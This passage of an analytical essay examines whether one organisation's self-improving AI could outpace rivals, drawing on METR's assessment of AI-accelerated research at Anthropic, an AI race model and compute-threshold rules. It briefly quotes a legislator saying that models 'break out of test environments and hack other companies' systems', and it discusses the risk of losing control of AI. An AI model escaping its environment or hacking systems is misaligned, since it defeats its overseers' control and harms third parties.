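Even if a gaming card could eventually train such an AI, training the first one might take far more computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued in reply to Byrnes that Christiano's case against sudden jumps still applies, because developers can make up for an inefficient early version by using more computing power. He expects somebody to use a large cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine an early version of the new method with language models, which would make the method useful sooner and its arrival less sudden.

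Greenblatt also disputes the lesson drawn from AlphaZero. He estimates that going from a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computing, if developers adapted the program properly at each size. Multiplying the cost of a $42,000 run by that much gives $1.3 million to $13 million. Thousands of companies could afford this, but few people working at home could.

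Byrnes replies that a slow transition would need an obstacle that lets a system do impressive work but keeps it below superintelligence despite hundreds of person-years of effort, and he can't see what that obstacle would be. Greenblatt suggests it could be inefficiency. A first version might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime, and eliminating that waste could take years. At the commenter's price, that much computing would cost $200 million, about what a leading company spends on a final training run, and only organisations that already have large clusters could try it early.

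In another reply, a commenter gave about a 3% chance to the extreme case, in which a team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-funded group builds powerful AI. Byrnes allows up to two years for the transition, so his scenario is broader and must be at least somewhat more likely.

### Have language models stalled?

Byrnes wrote in June 2025 that the world would find out quite soon whether language models could reach superintelligence. He used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, to show how long an idea can go undiscovered. Mathematicians had failed to prove it since 1859, and a $1 million prize had not produced a proof. Byrnes doubted that even billions of dollars would necessarily have done so.

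On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He wrote its 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 of the proof's modules passed.

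The result came much sooner than people expected. *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, in Monash Lens, reported that Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5, a commercially available model, in July to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebraic geometry. In August, Claude tried the Riemann hypothesis and produced only a partial result after 650 failed ideas. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American at the time that there was "no pathway" from those approaches to the full problem. A week before the proof appeared, forecasters were still predicting 2035.

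In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the matching situation in the full problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him and supplied dozens of steps that amazed him. So a first-rate mathematician chose the direction, and Claude did much of the work that followed.

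This counts against the second premise. Byrnes put the natural ceiling of language models at existing human knowledge, but Claude helped prove something that no human knew how to prove. He can't easily say that Claude was some other kind of AI, because his definition of a language model includes later training, tools and scaffolds. He also expected these models to remain research aids of the same general sort as Google, but Alpöge describes something much closer to a colleague.

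But mathematics suits these models unusually well, because a proof checker can immediately verify each step. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to work on anything that developers can test definitively, including better AI. However, the agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval failed to invent a good training technique, even though they could measure whether their techniques worked. Building up a company is harder to practise than mathematics or AI research, because the result may take years to arrive. The proof makes it less likely that language models will stall, but it doesn't show that they can do everything Byrnes says they can't.

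The proof is also a poor example of Byrnes's suggestion that a hard theorem may turn out to have an elegant proof. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". He expects others to simplify the argument a great deal, perhaps very soon. For now, the proof seems to combine new ideas with an enormous amount of machine work, which favours organisations with many chips.

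### Who would find the method first?

If language models keep improving at research, they may discover the cheaper method themselves. Byrnes disagrees with this prediction, but adds that he wouldn't much care if it came true, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery. It would matter a great deal for the number of organisations that could build self-improving AI, because whoever runs the most agents would have the best chance of finding the method, which again favours the leading companies.

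The leaders could also test more candidates than smaller groups, even if a cheap method lowered the price of a run for everyone. At $42,000 a run, the $25 billion a year that a leader spends on research computing would pay for almost 600,000 full-size runs. A new company that raised $1 billion and spent it all on runs could afford about 24,000, and a university group with $1 million could afford 24.

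One advantage of small groups is that they have less reason to stick with language models. A leading company has customers waiting for the next model and has spent years on the current approach. Byrnes thinks the discovery will come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish what they find, and he notes that people tinker far more on small clusters than on huge ones. He also expects that a group running such a cheap project would be under little pressure to earn money from early versions, so it might sell nothing before it succeeded. Such a group would not appear in any table of chip owners or research budgets.

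## If one organisation's AI starts to improve itself, can the others still follow?

The first self-improving AI could come from a company with a million chips or from a small group with a cheap new method. In either case, rivals will probably be working on something similar. If they are a few months behind, how many of them also build one depends on how much the leader can do in those months.

### How a lead grows

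The organisation with the best model can use it to build the next one, so it may also improve fastest. Revenue can widen the gap. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If two companies began a year with equal revenue and grew at those rates, the faster-growing one would end it earning about three times as much and could pay for far more chips.

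A leader can also keep its best model for its own staff, so that rivals can't train their own models on its outputs or rent it for their research. But the leader then loses the sales that would have paid for more chips.

Suppose a leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival when AI doubles the leader's rate of progress. The table shows the gap between them a year later. The second column gives the gap in months of progress at the old pace, and the third gives how long the rival would need to reach the level the leader has at that point.

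| What the follower does | Gap, in months of old-pace progress | Time to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles its speed on the same day | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Doubles its speed three months later | 6 | 3 months |
| Speeds up by half on the same day | 9 | 6 months |
| Never speeds up | 15 | 15 months |

The second row shows a follower that gets the same boost once its models are as good as the leader's were when it got the boost. The follower is still three months behind, but three months now brings as much progress as six months did at the old speed. If both companies later reached ten times the old speed, a three-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at the old speed. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relatively small gaps in technical skill could grow in this way into large gaps in capability and power.

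In the last row, the follower falls another month behind every month. To keep up, rivals would need the same speed-up, and whether they can get it depends on what causes it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence of such a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main figures.

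Using Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

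Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the scores were analysed, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the strongest models, which makes those models hard to tell apart.

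Including unreleased models affects the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change of pace before or after. The scores of Anthropic's internal models don't fit that pattern.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed when progress first picked up in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute highly significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

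Outsiders can't check the central conclusion because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is the real reason, Anthropic believes its rivals lack some of its knowledge and could quickly put that knowledge to use.

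Anthropic's public account had been more cautious. In August, the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

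### From doubled progress to a tenfold researcher

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the finding is much more dramatic than it sounds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI can double overall progress only by speeding up researchers far more than twofold.

If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the overall pace of progress requires algorithms to improve more than twice as fast. Suppose that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so that together they grow ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth, or 81-fold, into one. If compute still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth of improvement in one. Cotra's own range for this speed-up in algorithmic progress is two to three times.

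The second step takes into account that research needs experiments as well as labour. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and compute stays on its old trend, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so research that is two to three times faster needs four to nine times the labour. Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra concludes that AI may be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a multiple of about twelve.

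If better models keep speeding up the researchers who build them, the acceleration compounds. Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI, assuming that AI accounts for 80% of the increase in the overall 1.9-fold figure. Under their previous model, the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026 was less than 4%, even on the most aggressive settings. They now expect that in 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

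### Is AI really causing the speed-up?

Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings but later grew more doubtful. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he objects that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of faster progress, but not experimental compute. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. If Anthropic's experimental compute had grown to twice its trend level, that alone could have made progress 1.24 times as fast.

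Tadepalli also distrusts the twelvefold figure. It comes from Slack polls in which employees chose an emoji to show how much the latest model had sped up their work. Even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. On Tadepalli's assumptions, this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

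That probably underestimates AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant. But if the effects of extra experimental compute and this modest help multiply, progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. METR got the same figure when it included all developers.

How easily rivals can follow depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If extra experiments caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, any rival that can pay for as many chips can match it. If Anthropic's unreleased models caused it, a rival must first build models just as good, and Anthropic will have better ones by then.

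Data from OpenAI and Google suggests that AI is much less useful in ordinary research than benchmark scores imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates from those scores that the best models of 1 September should have completed 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. The figure from OpenAI's internal work was about twelve minutes (133 times shorter), and Google's was about nine minutes (177 times shorter). This is evidence against a rapid, industry-wide takeoff, but Anthropic has published no comparable data, so we can't tell whether it has pulled ahead.

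### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Even if AI did cause the doubling, progress might slow again once a company stopped adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration tests for this. Acceleration sustains itself if

*return to research* × *gain in research effort per index point* × *index points per unit of efficiency* > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. For the last term they use 6.5, the number of points models gain on Epoch AI's index when training compute is multiplied by e (about 2.7). They assume better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The gain in research effort per point must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

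At exactly that rate, each improvement produces another of the same size. A 1% efficiency gain raises the index by 0.065 points, which adds about 1% to research effort, enough to produce another 1% efficiency gain. If each point adds only 9% to research effort, the first 1% efficiency gain leads to a second of about 0.6%, and the gains keep shrinking with each round.

The 9% comes from comparing two models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is

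4^(1/16) = 1.09,

or 9% per point. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would take a ninefold gain.

The fourfold figure is doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes it to mean that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast without AI, and considers that very unlikely. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, bases an estimate on the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge each day. If the code is as good as before, Kwa calculates, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' productivity. Others at METR disagree, and Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per index point. The per-point calculation also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the index score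 of a different model, Opus 4.8.

These results are compatible with METR's. METR compared Anthropic's speed with its earlier speed while its staff, chips and models were all growing. Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if only the models improved. Cotra's estimate shows how both results can be true. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the research effort, or 7.5% per point over 16 points. A company could therefore double its pace, with AI responsible for most of the change, and still be well below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

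A recent change may not show up in the averages. Between the spring survey and the October polls, the speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff rose from four times to twelve. If both figures were accurate, and Anthropic's internal models gained fewer than eight points in between, each point would have raised the speed-up by at least 15% on average. But the two surveys used different methods, and Anthropic hasn't published the scores needed to check this.

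The threshold could also be wrong. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collected is that efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. The calibration is better evidence that the loop is getting stronger than that it is still safely below the threshold.

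### Google DeepMind's return

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in the organisation.

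The next month, however, the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The phrase there covers any AI that helps to build its successors, so people may still steer most of the work. AI's contribution may also have grown after the October report. But the index, which showed no acceleration in October, is stronger evidence than a remark in an interview.

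By late November, Google DeepMind had nevertheless caught up, with two new models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, among the best on public benchmarks. Tadepalli recalls that six months earlier its best public model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was far weaker than Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. SemiAnalysis had argued that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, citing departures from its reinforcement learning teams and poor use of its compute.

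The gap between Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's public models nearly closed in that half-year. If Anthropic had doubled its speed and Google DeepMind had not sped up, the gap should have grown by six months of progress at the old pace. Tadepalli accepts that Google DeepMind's internal models are probably still weaker, and few other followers own as many chips. But Google DeepMind returned to the front within months without an obvious lead in automated research, so such a lead was not yet decisive by late 2026.

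### What lets the others follow

Published methods have helped followers so far, and knowing that something works is useful too. A rival that learns a competitor has automated a certain kind of research can put its own people on the problem, even without the details. A leader can limit this help by publishing less, as Anthropic has done with its redactions, but it can't easily sell a much better model without revealing that such a model exists.

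Staff who move to a competitor take knowledge with them, but it goes out of date sooner when progress is faster. If the field is moving at twice its earlier speed, a researcher who spends three months between jobs falls as far behind as they would have in six months before. As agents take over more of the work, each employee may also understand less of what the company has discovered. Departures don't always decide which company wins, since Google DeepMind recovered despite losing people from important teams.

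Rivals can also **find the same improvements independently**, particularly when their agents are similar and have read the same papers. Suppose three rivals each have a 50% chance of finding an improvement within three months of the leader. At least one of them will find it 87.5% of the time, so the leader seldom keeps a discovery to itself. But if the leader makes ten discoveries, a typical rival will find only five of them in that time. Independent discovery therefore does more to stop a lead from growing without limit than to close it.

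Theft could close a gap faster than any of these. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company builds a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights.

The leader also runs into limits first. It needs compute for its experiments, and it has to find new ideas while followers can still use known ones. It also has to wait for a training run to produce each new generation. If a run takes three months, a follower three months behind is one generation behind. If efficiency gains shorten runs to three weeks, the same follower is about four generations behind, so followers lose this protection as runs get shorter. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

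Anthropic's statements imply that others can follow. Tom's Hardware reports that the company would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would just change who leads. Anthropic has a commercial reason to say this, but the claim is hard to reconcile with a belief that rivals can no longer catch up.

### One leader, several rivals or many?

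The evidence suggests that a few rivals could stay close to the leader. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all handed a good deal of their research to AI by late 2026, and none had turned this into a clear lead in the models it sold. All three could also pay for the extra chips that may explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

Many organisations are much less likely to follow, at least with today's methods. A newcomer can learn what to do from published ideas, former employees and stolen weights, but still needs the computing power to do it. The open-weight models that smaller organisations can download are only a few months behind the leaders' models, but the leaders make more progress in those months as they speed up. More organisations could follow if someone discovered a cheap new method and published it.

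To become the single leader, an organisation would need a self-improvement loop that passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, and it would have to speed up greatly before its nearest rival reached the same point. No one has yet shown either. With a lag of three months, the leader would have very little time. The forecasts for 2027 still make this possibility worth taking seriously. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, who argued in 2018 that the runner-up would not be far behind, now thinks very rapid progress may come very soon. This doesn't contradict his earlier argument, because the runner-up may be moving just as fast, but each month of delay would put a follower further behind than it would at a slower pace.

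Public rankings might not reveal in time that one company was pulling away. That company would have good reason to keep its strongest models for research and sell only something slightly better than its rivals' products. Outsiders would then see a close race while the gap between the companies' internal models grew.

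## Does a larger field raise the danger, and would rules based on compute reach it?

When several organisations are only months apart, each has a reason to skip precautions that would slow it down. Adding more organisations might make this worse, even if all of them would prefer to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem, which researchers still use to think about AI races.

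### When safety costs speed

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

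Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 1. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.6, its score would be 0.3, and the weaker team could win by choosing a level just below 0.2. That would give the weaker team nearly a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to losing. The stronger team therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.4. The weaker team could then match its score only by dropping all precautions, which would make a disaster certain. The stronger team wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

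If enmity is only 0.5, the stronger team can choose a safety level of 0.8, which lowers the chance of disaster to 20%. The weaker team would have to set its own safety below 0.4 to win. It gains nothing by doing so, because it values a rival's success half as much as its own, and a 40% chance of its own success is therefore worth no more to it than an 80% chance of the rival's. In general, the winner's safety is the gap between the top two teams divided by enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1.

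A third team with a capability of 0.3 would change nothing, since it couldn't win even if it took no precautions. But if the weaker of the original two had a capability of 0.8, the gap between them would shrink to 0.1 and, at an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would rise to 90%. In this version of the model, adding teams raises the danger because it makes it more likely that one is close behind the leader.

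### More teams, more hostility, more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know less. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose

*s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

A team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway. With more teams, each one wins less often, so it has less to lose by being careless.

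If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1.

This table gives the chance of disaster, worked out from the model's formulas for a few invented cases.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
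| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger, and so does a higher *μ*, which makes differences in capability matter more than differences in caution. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, so when *μ* is 5 the teams are usually too far apart for this to decide who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes capability as how quickly a firm could build the AI with its talent and money if it took no precautions.

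Adding teams usually raises the danger too. The exception is the middle column when *μ* is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

Teams are safest when they know nothing, because they can't tell that a rival is close. AI companies in late 2026 were nearer to the last column, since anyone could compare their public models, though not those they kept private. Hiding test results might therefore make a race safer in the short run, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other and reach agreements.

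All of these percentages depend on assumptions that nobody has measured. In the model, every team has the same enmity and the same view of what counts as a disaster. There is only one race, with one winner, and only the winner's carelessness can hurt anyone.

### Would poorly funded teams cut the most safety?

An organisation that can't compete on scale has a reason to try to get ahead by taking more risks with safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first.

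The model supports only part of this argument. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, a team that knows its capability is 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.15, while one with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.45. The weak team takes a third as much care but still loses, because the strongest team always wins in this version of the model. Weak teams do harm by making stronger teams afraid of losing, which leads them to take less care.

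Company budgets also suggest that cutting safety work would not save a weak developer enough money to catch up. OpenAI spent 35 times as much on research computing in 2024 as MiniMax did in a comparable year. Suppose both had used a fifth of that spending for safety work. If MiniMax had moved its share to making its models more capable, OpenAI would still have spent 28 times as much as MiniMax on capabilities.

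Cutting safety work can save a lot of time, though. If a leader spends three months testing each model before using it, a follower that is three months behind can catch up by skipping the tests. A company could also let its agents do research without waiting for people to check the results, a step that was already slowing work at Anthropic. So the argument is weak for a developer with a thirtieth of the leader's budget and a model years behind, but much stronger for one whose model is nearly as good.

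That describes the large companies at least as well as the small ones. Anthropic has said it would pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* discusses the two richest competitors, the United States and China, and warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

Still, weak developers matter even if they can't win. If the first success doesn't stop everyone else, a careless developer may reach the same capability a few months or years later, when it costs less. The risks then add up even without a race. If each organisation that reaches the capability has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10% with five such organisations and 64% with fifty. A developer that never reaches it adds nothing to this total, however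 careless it is.

### What people do when they fall behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this kind of pressure on human players, who raced in pairs and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps, compared with one for Safe, and gave a higher immediate payoff. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback, and the risk rose with how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further one.

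The preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was imitation. Among players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence that falling behind mattered was weaker, despite the paper's title. After both players had chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe fell by about a quarter for each step a player was ahead, but this was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Winners chose Unsafe somewhat more often than losers, as expected in a game where Unsafe is the faster option.

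The players were not AI developers, and they all started from the same position, so anyone who fell behind could hope to recover. The experiment is therefore better evidence about two close rivals than about a small company competing with OpenAI. It suggests that carelessness by one leading developer could make the others careless too.

Comparing the safety practices of real developers by size is harder, because the largest ones have to disclose the most. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Known failures therefore come disproportionately from companies that people are watching. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains that AI companies write their own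 rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". This shows that size does not guarantee good practice. A small developer with no recorded incidents may be careful, may have models too weak to cause any, or may have nobody checking.

### Rules that count FLOP

A compute threshold applies a rule to any model whose training used more than a certain number of FLOP. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and its law places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

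The main advantage of this method is that a developer can estimate the FLOP before training starts, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. The threshold also exempts small developers, because under the earlier assumptions of $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $22 million and one of 10^26 about $225 million.

However, models with similar abilities can fall on different sides of the two thresholds. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. GPT-4.5 was probably above both, since 65,000 chips running for 120 days would perform about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, is below both. One large run can bring a company like OpenAI under California's law, but a follower that trains efficiently might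 never cross the threshold.

The revenue test also exempts new companies without sales from California's heavier duties, even if they have raised $1 billion to pursue self-improvement and could afford a run of 10^26 FLOP. The version of the federal FRONTIER Act introduced in July avoided this gap. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the bill's basic duties depended on compute, with no minimum revenue, while a top tier covered roughly five companies.

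Thresholds also go out of date. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in just over two years. LawAI, a legal research group, expects any threshold to become obsolete, partly because of distillation and because models can do better by using more compute when they answer. It still prefers compute thresholds to ones based on the developer, as long as regulators can update the number quickly.

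One version of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, tried to make its compute threshold update automatically. *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that this version also covered models trained with less compute if their developers expected them to match what more than 10^26 FLOP could achieve in 2024. That accounts for efficiency gains but makes the rule much less simple, because a developer has to predict performance and a regulator has to judge whether the prediction was honest.

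The thresholds in these laws are also a poor way to detect self-improvement, because they are based on the compute used for a particular model. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A company could run thousands of experiments and tens of thousands of AI systems doing research without any of that work counting towards the threshold. This hardly matters if the law already covers the company.

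### Chips at the border

Export controls limit access to chips rather than measuring how developers use them, and they apply before any training begins. The United States restricts which AI chips companies can sell to Chinese buyers, so the controls affect developers that American safety laws can't reach.

Rules based on compute depend on knowing where the chips end up. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that the company Megaspeed had allegedly diverted to China. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang claimed he was unaware of any diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that Nvidia had counted every chip it shipped to Megaspeed.

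Even if some chips are smuggled, export controls can limit how many organisations can sustain an attempt to build self-improving AI, but they do much less to prevent a single large training run. A developer that illegally obtained 50,000 H100s would have about 3% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, far too little to keep up with the leaders' research. But in 120 days those chips could do about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for a training run above California's threshold.

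Export controls may also encourage the developers they restrict to look for methods that need fewer chips. Kimi K2.5 came from a company under these controls, but that doesn't prove the controls caused the model's efficiency, since any developer with a small budget has the same motive.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which was law. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

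Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised **FRONTIER Act** prescribes the least of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would have independent organisations do the checking. The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and public use. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

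Rules on internal testing are especially important for self-improvement, because a licence that applies only on release would not stop a company from keeping its strongest model for its own research. The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the government's testing centre, limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model, and require companies to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

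The draft's biggest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start until 18 months after enactment. If the bill became law in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher.

All three bills would work best if few companies needed checking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates that there are about five frontier laboratories and suggests that, at this scale, government assessors could be faster and more independent than private ones. A testing agency might be able to test five companies, but it would need a very different system to test two hundred.

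### A treaty that also restricts research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, wants to stop the race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out its proposal for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would limit further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP.

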